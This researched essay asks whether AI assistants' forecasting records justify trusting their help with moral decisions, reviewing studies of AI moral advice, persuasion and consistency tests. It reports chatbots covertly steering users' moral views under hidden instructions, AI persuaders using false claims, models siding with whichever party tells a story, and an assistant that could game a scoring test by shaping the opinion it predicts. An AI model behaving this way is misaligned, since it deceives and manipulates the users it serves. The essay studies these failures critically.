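"Help" covers several things, and the argument is much better for some of them than for others.

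| Part of the help | Example | Support from a forecasting record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts | Whether your brother is likely to keep his flat | Strong, because events can still check it |
| Structure | Asking whether you would do the same for a friend | Moderate, and weaker if the assistant chooses what to leave out |
| Numbers | How much his claim must count to outweigh the charity's | Strong for the probabilities, none for the weight |
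| Weighing | How much his claim does count | Very little |

Help with facts hardly needs an argument from transfer, because forecasts about your brother's rent are still forecasts. These forecasts can also matter a great deal. Finnveden lists three ways that better reasoning could help moral deliberation, and two are help with facts: showing people what a moral principle would realistically lead to, and explaining the empirical reasons why people disagree, so that they can choose which sources of their intuitions to trust. The third is forecasting which ways of deliberating will go wrong. This is also a prediction, but someone must first decide what counts as going wrong, and people with different values may disagree about that.

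Premise 3 is partly right about structure. A contradiction is a fault in reasoning on any subject, and Shulman's rule about swapping the sides works as well on a family quarrel as on a political one. Other forecasting habits don't carry over, such as starting from past frequencies. What most people give their brothers is an excellent starting point for predicting how much you will give yours, but not for deciding how much you should give him. Taking the median of many opinions has a similar problem. It helps when everyone is estimating the same number, but people who disagree about family duty may not be estimating the same thing.

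Researchers could still learn something about how an assistant should structure its help by comparing different designs. Irving and Askell think a finding that one debate format reliably beats another is more likely to hold up in new conditions than a finding that either format is good enough. Similarly, if people forecast better when an assistant gives objections before its own opinion than when it gives its opinion first, that would be some reason to prefer hearing objections first on values too, though it wouldn't show that anyone should trust the assistant on them.

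Numbers need to be taken apart. Suppose $20,000 would raise the chance that your brother keeps his flat this year from 50% to 90%, and that the charity could use the same money to keep five strangers in their homes who would otherwise lose them. Your gift to him buys 0.4 of a home on average, and your gift to the charity buys 5. You should favour your brother only if his keeping a home counts for more than

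5 / 0.4 = 12.5

times as much as a stranger's. Now suppose the assistant corrects the first forecast, because he had a 70% chance of keeping the flat anyway. The gift buys only 0.2 of a home, and the break-even weight doubles to 25. Someone who thought a brother should count about fifteen times as much as a stranger would change their mind, and the assistant would have changed it with an ordinary forecast.

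The assistant has not yet said whether 15 is reasonable. If it then suggests 10, that figure will look just like the others, but no similar track record will support it.

Premise 3 is weakest on the weighing itself. Forecasters also weigh things, such as a past frequency against this morning's news. A forecaster who gives the news too much weight gets worse scores, and over hundreds of questions those scores show how much weight the news deserves. But an assistant's forecasting record would be the same whether it thought a brother should count three times as much as a stranger or thirty times as much. The record therefore doesn't show that an assistant good at the first kind of weighing is good at the second, though their similarity makes that natural to assume.

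## What happens when people take moral and political questions to an AI?

An assistant might suggest counting a brother ten times as much as a stranger. It has no track record on such weights, but people may adopt the figure anyway. Since 2022, researchers have run many experiments in which people read a language model's advice on moral and political questions or discussed them with it. The models often changed people's answers. Researchers usually measured how far opinions moved, how sure people felt or how much they liked the advice. They rarely measured whether anyone's judgment had improved.

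### Contradictory advice on the trolley problem

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this two weeks after OpenAI released it in late 2022, varying the wording and starting a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

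The researchers kept three answers on each side and showed one to each participant in an online experiment. Participants then judged a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can pull a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, you can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of pulling the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

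The advice shifted judgments in both versions. In the bridge version, the majority view even changed with the advice. The advice had almost the same effect whether participants read that it came from ChatGPT or from a "moral advisor".

80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But what they said they would have thought on their own also differed depending on whether they had read an argument for or against the sacrifice. The arguments were assigned at random, so the two groups' answers should have matched. Participants apparently adopted ChatGPT's position and then remembered it as their own.

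The size of the effect is uncertain. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice. They had planned this exclusion in advance, but it removed people who took little notice of the advice, so the effect across all participants was probably smaller. Every participant also received advice, so the experiment compared two opposing pieces of advice and can't show how far either one moved people from the judgment they would have made without it.

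*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's did, though some decisions were harder to sway, especially those based on negative emotions. People who worried more about being wrong were easier to influence, but people who trusted AI more were not.

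Inconsistency was the main complaint in 2023, but some later models are much more consistent. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) found that GPT-4o still gave mixed answers to the trolley problem, favouring the sacrifice 41.5% of the time and opposing it 30.7% of the time, while o1-mini favoured it 99.2% of the time. A consistent adviser isn't necessarily better, because its mistakes push all its users the same way.

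In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) asked whether people change their minds because they find the reasons convincing or because they defer, that is, accept a view because of its source. They used everyday dilemmas between helping yourself and helping someone else, rather than ones few people ever face, such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge.

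In the first study, participants trusted a human philosopher more than a language model but followed identical advice from each equally often. In the second, participants first saw the model give either sensible advice or irrelevant, inappropriate advice. The quality of that advice did not affect how persuasive they found its next recommendation. In the third, the model backed its recommendation with good reasons, absurd reasons or none. Giving good reasons made the advice no more persuasive than giving none, and absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

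Landes and colleagues conclude that people consider each answer separately and defer to it if it seems good enough. This deference is odd, since trust in the adviser made no difference to it. Another possibility is that seeing a recommendation without reasons on a familiar problem prompts people to think of the reasons themselves. Either way, the second study weakens the hope that users will trust an assistant on values only as far as its record deserves, because participants had just seen a bad record and took no account of it.

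### Why highly rated advice may not be right

Models appear to do much better when people grade their advice. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 ethical dilemmas with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. The 900 Americans who rated the advice judged the model's to be more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, with no significant difference in nuance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In a study with 501 raters, the older GPT-3.5 also scored slightly better than ordinary people at explaining moral judgments. Scientific American quotes the team's conclusion that language models "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

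Because lay raters may miss subtle mistakes, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) also included business students and a small panel of ethics scholars and clergy. On 20 of Appiah's dilemmas, GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's for usefulness on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When people had to choose between the two without knowing the source, they chose GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made that comparison.

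In a further experiment with 642 people, participants who had seen no advice favoured a human adviser over an AI in 72.6% of choices. The figure fell to 53.2% among people who read both answers with the sources named, and to 46.3% among those who read them with the sources hidden. Reading the advice evidently made people more willing to take it from an AI.

Meincke and colleagues explicitly define quality as perceived usefulness, which is a reasonable measure if you want to know whether people will use a moral adviser. But unlike a Brier score, their quality scores depend entirely on what raters thought.

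Suppose seven out of ten people believe family comes first, and the other three believe a stranger's need counts equally. An adviser that works out each person's view and agrees with it could get the highest rating from all ten. If there is a right answer, the adviser would have misled at least three of them.

Writing style can also raise a model's score. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which could explain part of its lead. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans compare GPT-4's moral evaluations with undergraduates', and the model again did better when raters didn't know the source. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that the difference lay in the writing. Meincke and colleagues reduced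 this problem by giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's prose to imitate.

Comparing a model's answers with an ethicist's isn't a test of accuracy either, because ethicists disagree. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* gives the example of MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from a professional's judgments. It needed one definite answer for each training case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and at best it could predict what its trainer would say.

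Researchers can sometimes find faults in moral advice without knowing the right answer. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models favoured inaction even more than people do. The models also leaned towards one of the answers "yes" and "no", which people didn't. This bias may lead a model to recommend opposite actions when someone reverses the wording of a question, and at least one of those recommendations must be wrong. Maier, who worked on the study, warns that the high ratings for model advice don't mean it is sounder.

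### How far one conversation moves people

The models in those early studies were weak persuaders by current standards. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested recent models against people who persuade competitively or professionally. In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat in which a person or an AI argued for it. The median chat lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

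The AI systems raised agreement by roughly 13 points compared with the control group. Every group of humans achieved less:

| Persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

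Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group the persuader came from. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21p, compared with about 7p for canvassers who knew the charity.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the 13 groups in the analysis, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect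 and the number of accurate claims for only 75%, so false claims appear to have helped persuade people too.

Participants couldn't tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as closely associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. This is direct evidence that people's ratings of a conversation can fail to reflect its accuracy, even on facts that anyone could have looked up. It also weakens the case for relying on an assistant for the factual side of a moral question, because people can check a forecast about a brother's rent against what happens, but they won't check 37 claims in 14 minutes.

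When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a larger share of the AI's effect, between 36% and 42%, remained after a month. That study also found that conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message from the same model.

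Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for signs that AI persuasion is already changing politics and finds none, despite how persuasive AI is in tests. Tadepalli considers persuasion a rare case of a hard-to-grade skill whose test results can be compared with the real world, and here the two didn't match. However, successful covert persuasion would be hard to spot.

A field experiment published a week later gives firmer evidence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

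Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbot users don't have to sit through an argument about politics.

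That reassurance is weaker for value reflection. Someone who asks an assistant what they owe their brother has started the conversation and is paying full attention. The important question is then whether the assistant takes a side. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model told to argue a position shifted people's political views, while the same kind of conversation without that instruction had no detectable effect. The estimate for conversations without the instruction was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

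### Assistants meant to help people reflect

Philosophers have proposed assistants that would help with moral questions without arguing for a view. The two best-known designs differ in what the user has to do.

In 2018, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an adviser that takes your principles as given and works out what they imply. If you told it that your brother counts fifteen times as much as a stranger, it would calculate the break-even weight for your $20,000 and tell you whether he or the charity should get the money. The design relies mostly on facts and arithmetic, which are the kinds of help that a forecasting record supports best.

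But you have to supply the number fifteen yourself. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024) objects that people's values often change and that people may not recognise their values or be able to state them. An adviser that helps you find your number is doing more than applying it.

Appealing to someone's values is also a way of persuading them. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), chatbots used participants' values to argue for higher or lower defence spending. Attitudes shifted measurably, most among moderates and slight conservatives. Other participants resisted, and some conservatives changed the subject to immigration when the chatbot argued for cuts. The researchers place their own chatbots in a "gray zone between decision support and attitudinal targeting". The kind of adviser Giubilini and Savulescu describe would know your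 values in detail, so its maker could misuse that knowledge to persuade you.

In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a different design, an assistant that mainly asks questions, as Socrates did. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) develops the idea into a conversational bot called SocrAI. It would ask what evidence you have, what you mean by a word such as "fair", and whether your conclusion follows. It is meant to improve your moral reasoning, so it wouldn't start from any particular ethical theory.

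Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, point out that the assistant would also judge whether your conclusion is ethically plausible, which brings in some moral content. Even without that step, somebody has to choose the questions. "How would you feel if your brother lost his flat?" and "Would you accept that reason from a stranger's brother?" are both fair, but they would probably lead you to give different gifts.

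As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised test of whether either design leads people to better moral judgments. The adviser that applies stated principles seems to be untested. Researchers have tested assistants similar to the one that asks questions, but mostly to see whether questions can change people's minds.

PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment in which one version of a chatbot asked reflective questions to get people to persuade themselves of an opposing view. Across all versions of the chatbot, people moved about 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the opposing view.

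*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on moral questions. The researchers asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. Participants then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that posed as a neutral ethics coach and mostly asked questions. It had hidden instructions to lower any rating above five and raise any rating below five. Participants discussed four other cases with a chatbot that avoided moral subjects.

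| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cases the chatbot tried to make seem worse | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Cases it tried to make seem less bad | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Cases discussed with the control chatbot | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Participants found the coach no more convincing than the control chatbot, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that they hadn't noticed the influence. (Nothing in those ratings asked them directly.)

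The design makes the size of the change hard to trust. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate again, and the coach always pushed in that direction. The control cases started near the middle on average, so upward and downward drift would largely cancel out in their average. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses rule this explanation out. A better experiment would choose the direction of the push at random, so that the coach would push some people who began at eight towards nine.

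*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested whether an AI system could strengthen or weaken people's opinions on subjects such as housing and immigration through conversation. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, and the researchers found no evidence that they made anyone more confident. Losing confidence might be an improvement for someone who had been too sure. We could check this for forecasts by measuring the person's calibration, but we can't say how confident someone should have been in a view on immigration.

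*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) uses a design closer to how people ordinarily reflect. Participants discuss with a chatbot whether economic growth can help the environment. The chatbot stays balanced, opposes them or agrees with them. Each participant then talks to another person until the two reach a consensus. This design can show how a chatbot's stance affects a later conversation between people, though two people can agree on a bad answer.

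User satisfaction is the easiest outcome to measure, but it may favour the wrong design. Almost everyone disliked the Socratic assistant in Ming's forecasting pilot. A developer who chose a moral assistant by its user ratings might reject a Socratic one before anyone knew whether it helps.

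## How could an aid to value reflection be tested without resolved answers?

Researchers can test judgment about values for properties that good judgment should have even when nobody knows the right answer. For example, a person's judgments shouldn't contradict each other or depend on which assistant the person happened to get. Some of these tests also work on forecasts, where researchers can later check whether the people or models that passed were also right. For values, neither later events nor high user ratings will show that an assistant improves anyone's judgment, and a bad assistant can pass any one of these tests.

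### Consistency

If a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, at least one forecast is wrong, and we know this before anyone votes. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a test. They wrote sets of logically related questions, put each question to a language model separately, and measured how badly the answers broke ten rules of probability. Two of the rules are:

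Negation: P(A) + P(not A) = 1

Conditional: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)

Their main measure of a violation is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's answers. They compared the violations with the models' Brier scores on resolved questions. A correlation near 1 means the models with the worst violations were also the least accurate.

| Rule | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions written from news articles |
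| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional rule was a good guide to accuracy, but some of the other rules were nearly useless. This may be partly because a forecaster who says 50% to everything obeys the negation rule perfectly but breaks the conditional one, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. General ability also explains some of the correlation. The models' error rates on MMLU, a broad academic exam, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the combined figures. The researchers also tested only eight models and excluded any setup that forecast worse than always saying 50%.

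Removing contradictions doesn't reliably make forecasts more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that forecasts a 40% chance that a candidate wins by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance that the candidate wins by at least 5%. These can't both be right, since anyone who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%. Changing both forecasts to 45% removes the contradiction. This improves both if the true chances are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast, which was correct, less accurate.

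Yuan and colleagues also tried several ways to remove contradictions from GPT-5.1's forecasts. An off-the-shelf language model removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. A model they trained to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts improved the score by 9.3% and removed most of the contradictions. But they trained that model partly on how earlier questions had turned out, and nobody has such data for values.

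Easy checks may also stop separating good forecasters from bad ones. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models scored very well on two simple consistency measures. Models still fail harder versions. When GPT-5.1 forecast an event and its opposite in separate queries, the two probabilities typically added up to about 22 percentage points above or below 100%.

For values, the simplest counterpart is to ask the same question in different ways. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, compared models' answers across paraphrases, related questions, answer formats and four languages. The models were fairly consistent, though less so on euthanasia than on Thanksgiving. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) proposes a stricter version in which the model is told to keep to one ethical theory and only small details of the scenario change.

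A test of an assistant should look at its users' answers as well as its own. If you decide after one conversation that your brother should get at least $10,000 of the inheritance, and after another that he should get less than $5,000, you have contradicted yourself. Your preferences could also be circular: you would rather help your brother than the charity, rather help the charity than save the money, and rather save the money than help your brother. You might then pay a small fee for each switch and end up where you started, minus the fees, which is the counterpart to the trader's guaranteed profit. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing decisions for such circular preferences.

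We can sometimes tell that a detail shouldn't affect the answer even when we don't know what the right answer is. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of identical job applications under different names. We may not know whether to call the applicant back, but most people agree that the name shouldn't decide it. The order in which you list the charity and your brother shouldn't matter either. But a consistency test can't settle whether it should matter that he is your brother, because that is what you are trying to work out.

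Passing a consistency test would show that a person or an assistant applies a stable standard, but an assistant that always put family first would pass as easily as one that always put family last. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) show how training can make a model more consistent without improving its judgment. They rewarded a small Google model for arguing well about 156 dilemmas from classic novels, with the model judging its own arguments. After training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous cases, down from 14.3%. But it accepted the user's framing of a problem in 7.5% of posts, up from 5.2%, and its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

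### Later endorsement

The question "How much should I give my brother?" never resolves, but an assistant could state the probability that you will still stand by your gift in a year, and researchers could score that forecast when the year is up. A good score would show that the assistant can tell which of your views are likely to last, and that would be useful to know before you give him $20,000.

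Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried something similar over minutes instead of a year. More than 800 people quickly judged how likely a statement was to be true and could then revise their answer. Some statements needed rough estimation, such as "a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg". For these, people had 15 seconds to give a first answer and up to four more minutes to think. Other statements were claims by politicians, which people could research online. The researchers then trained algorithms to predict the slow answers from a mixture of quick and slow ones.

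The best algorithm had a mean squared error of 0.098 on the estimation questions, against 0.138 for always predicting that the person would say 50%. On the political claims the improvement was smaller, with an error of 0.123 against 0.137. The algorithm also ignored who was answering, because the data didn't let the researchers separate differences between people from noise. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to predict what one particular person will come to think. Predicting that everyone would reach the true answer with full confidence did far worse, with errors of 0.216 and 0.242, so predicting a person's considered answer is a different task from finding the right one.

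Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was poorly suited to testing their method, partly because people's slow answers were too similar to their quick ones. They also pointed out that the method doesn't need questions with objective answers. They asked researchers how useful papers were for their own work, but collected too few responses to use.

A small later study did use moral questions. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), nine people had a structured conversation of about 18 minutes with a system and then labelled 50 cases from the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Models built from the conversations predicted each person's labels with 65% accuracy, against 53% for a baseline. But the conversation came before the labels, so it may have influenced them.

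The main weakness of any endorsement test is that the assistant can change the opinion it is predicting. If an assistant knows the true probability p of an event and reports it, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p), where lower is better. Suppose that, left alone, you have a 60% chance of standing by your decision. An honest assistant says 60% and has an expected score of 0.24. Another assistant spends the year reminding you how right you were, which raises the chance to 90%. It says 90% and has an expected score of 0.09, so the assistant that interfered does better on the test.

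Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* suggests that forecasts which affect their own outcomes will become a serious problem only once people trust AI forecasters a great deal. That seems right for elections and share prices, but when the forecast is about a user's private opinion, it becomes a serious problem once that one user trusts the forecaster.

An assistant can change a person's preferences without intending to. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preference was weak or uncertain. The way a researcher asks about a preference can also change it. People who consult an assistant about a hard choice presumably have uncertain preferences.

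Researchers could reduce the problem by sealing the prediction at the start and taking the assistant away from a random half of its users for the year. They should also follow people who never had it. These steps wouldn't undo the effect of the first conversation, and in the Hong Kong study of a chatbot ethics coach, the coach's effect was still present two weeks later. For a stronger test, researchers would tell people exactly what instructions the assistant had, then ask whether they still stand by their answer.

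### Opposed assistants

Researchers could also slant the assistant deliberately. They could randomly assign people to an assistant with hidden instructions to favour either family or strangers, then compare the two groups' decisions. If the first group gives the brother $13,000 on average and the second gives him $7,000, much of the decision depends on the assistant. If both groups give about $10,000, people are either correcting for the slant or ignoring the assistant.

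Existing evidence suggests that the gap would be large. Opposite advice from ChatGPT reversed the majority view on whether to push a stranger off a bridge. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) found that the advice influenced people even when ChatGPT gave no argument. People given bare advice have no reasoning to examine, so we can infer little about their own reflection from their agreement.

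Each person could also talk to both assistants, in random order. If people reach the same conclusions whichever assistant they talk to first, those conclusions don't depend on chance. Debate puts both sides in a single conversation. In an example from *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, two systems argue over a holiday. One objects that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that the express service takes only two weeks, which you can check. Irving and Askell warn that debate is useless when the judge has nothing to check, as with a coin toss that only the debaters saw. In a debate about your brother, you could check how much rent he owes but not how much weight he deserves. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) adds that good moral reasoning can be hard to tell from rhetoric that merely justifies a conclusion.

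Convergence can also have bad causes. Two assistants built on the same model may argue over how to divide the money without ever mentioning that you could lend it or keep some. Their users would agree with each other but miss the same options. Two equally strong pushes in opposite directions might also cancel out, leaving everyone near the middle whether or not the middle is sensible. If more than one answer is defensible, a lasting disagreement doesn't prove that either assistant is bad.

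### The echo test

An assistant may have no fixed slant and simply restate users' own opinions in better prose. This is hard to detect in a single conversation, because the user may have been right. It is easier to detect over many conversations, because the views the assistant expresses change to match each user's.

Someone who is responding to new evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way it will move them. If you are 70% confident and know that an hour's research will leave you more confident, you should be more confident already. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use this principle to test language models. They fit a line to many cases:

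change in view = a + M × opening view

M should be zero. If it is positive, views that start high tend to rise more than views that start low. With M at 0.1, a model that starts at 80% moves up 6 points more than one that starts at 20%.

When six models reasoned step by step, M averaged 0.037 per step on forecasting questions and 0.103 on opinions from a forum where people invite others to change their minds. On the forecasting questions, higher M went with worse Brier scores. This is some evidence that M tracks bad reasoning, though even the models with an M of zero did only slightly better than always answering 50%. The forum questions have no resolved answers, so He and colleagues could not check the link there.

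To test an assistant, researchers would apply the same formula to people's views before and after a conversation. They would also need an unassisted group for comparison, because people who give extreme answers tend to give more moderate ones the second time, and that change could hide an echo. The test would still miss a shift that is the same for every user. If an assistant moved everyone 15 points towards favouring family, only a would change, and M would stay at zero.

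A simpler version asks the assistant about the same quarrel from both sides. You describe your brother's request for money, and then someone describes it as he would. If the assistant tells each of you that you're in the right, it is siding with whoever tells the story. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' model sided with both narrators in 45.3% of everyday conflicts before training and 44.0% afterwards, although its verdicts had become much more stable when the order of the options changed. An assistant that always sided with the lender, whoever told the story, would still pass this test.

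Scoring the quality of people's reasoning doesn't solve the problem. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), groups discussed moral questions with a supportive AI teammate, a contrarian one or none. They scored higher when their claims came with reasons or qualifications. Groups with the supportive teammate scored 0.86, those with the contrarian 0.77 and those without AI 0.76. Support may help people think, but it may also help them find reasons for what they already believed, which would raise their scores too.

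### A paired trial with invented numbers

Each of these tests is easier to interpret if the same people also make forecasts, because the forecasts show whether passing the test is related to being right. The following trial illustrates this with invented results.

Nine hundred people answer 40 forecasting questions and 40 value questions on a scale from 0 to 100. On the value questions, 100 means giving everything to the person closest to you. Everyone answers once, has time to reconsider, and answers again. Some questions appear twice in different words. Researchers randomly assign 300 people to each of three groups:

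- The unassisted group has a search engine and can see any market price.
- The assisted group has the ordinary assistant as well.
- The slanted group has the same assistant with hidden instructions, an idea borrowed from the "noisy" assistant in the 991-person experiment. For half of this group it pushes answers up, and for the other half it pushes them down.

The table shows one set of results for the forecasts and two possible sets for the value questions.

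| Measure | Forecasts | Values, result A | Values, result B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score, unassisted → assisted | 0.22 → 0.17 | – | – |
| Contradictory answers, unassisted → assisted | 30% → 18% | 30% → 19% | 30% → 12% |
| Gap between the two slanted halves | 6 points | 7 points | 32 points |
| Echo (M), assisted minus unassisted | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

The assistant made people's forecasts more accurate and less contradictory, and people mostly resisted the slanted version. Result A is the same pattern on values, which would support the view that the benefit carries over from forecasting to values. People seem to use the assistant in the same way on both kinds of question, and that way of using it works on forecasts, where we can check the answers.

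Result B would count against transfer, because people moved wherever the slanted assistant pushed them, and the ordinary assistant drove them further towards their initial views. If the trial had measured only consistency, result B would have looked like the better of the two, because it has the fewest contradictions.

With 150 people in each slanted half and a standard deviation of 30 points between people, each gap has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Chance could therefore explain the difference between gaps of 6 and 7, but not the difference between either of those and a gap of 32.

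The forecasts could also turn out in ways that make the value results tell us little. If the slanted halves were 32 points apart on the forecasts too, people would have become more accurate largely by copying a good assistant, and copying it on values would mean adopting whatever weights it happens to have. If contradictions fell on the forecasts but the Brier score didn't improve, fewer contradictions wouldn't be a sign of better judgment even where we can check, and we would have no reason to treat them as one on values.

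Even with result A, the trial can detect a shift in answers without showing what caused it. Suppose the ordinary assistant lowers the average answer on the value questions from 60 to 52. It may have corrected a bias towards family, or it may have a mild slant that nobody chose.

The slanted group also raises an ethical problem, because some participants may keep the views they were pushed into. The researchers should use imaginary cases, explain the slant afterwards, and check later whether the explanation worked.

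### Testing the assistant that people will use

The trial's results apply only to the assistant it tested. An assistant that gives estimates and one that only asks questions are different aids, even when they run on the same model. In Ming's pilot, people inclined to copy the model gained nothing from the Socratic version, which withheld answers.

Developers have good reasons to choose assistants that ask questions when the subject is values. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) describes an agent for personal decisions that asks reflective questions and tells users who want a recommendation that it can't give advice. If a company tested an assistant that supplies probabilities and then released one like this for moral questions, we would learn almost nothing about the released product from the forecasting result. Much of the measured benefit might have come from the probabilities, which the released product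 wouldn't supply.

Later training can also change an assistant. Forethought warns that rewarding a system for responses people find helpful could make it more persuasive instead of more truthful in areas where people have trouble telling the difference. A company that retrains its assistant on user ratings after the trial should therefore repeat the trial. It should also keep the test questions out of the training, or the assistant may learn to pass without getting any better, as the model trained on novels did with the order of options.

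The trial would also need to change to test an assistant that asks questions. The Reflecti-Mate study didn't ask participants to reach a decision, which makes sense for a sensitive personal choice, but without one, researchers can't compare decisions across wordings or ask about them a year later. The trial would have to ask for a provisional answer. It would also have to use the questioning version for the forecasts, where it may well do worse than an assistant that just gives people a number.
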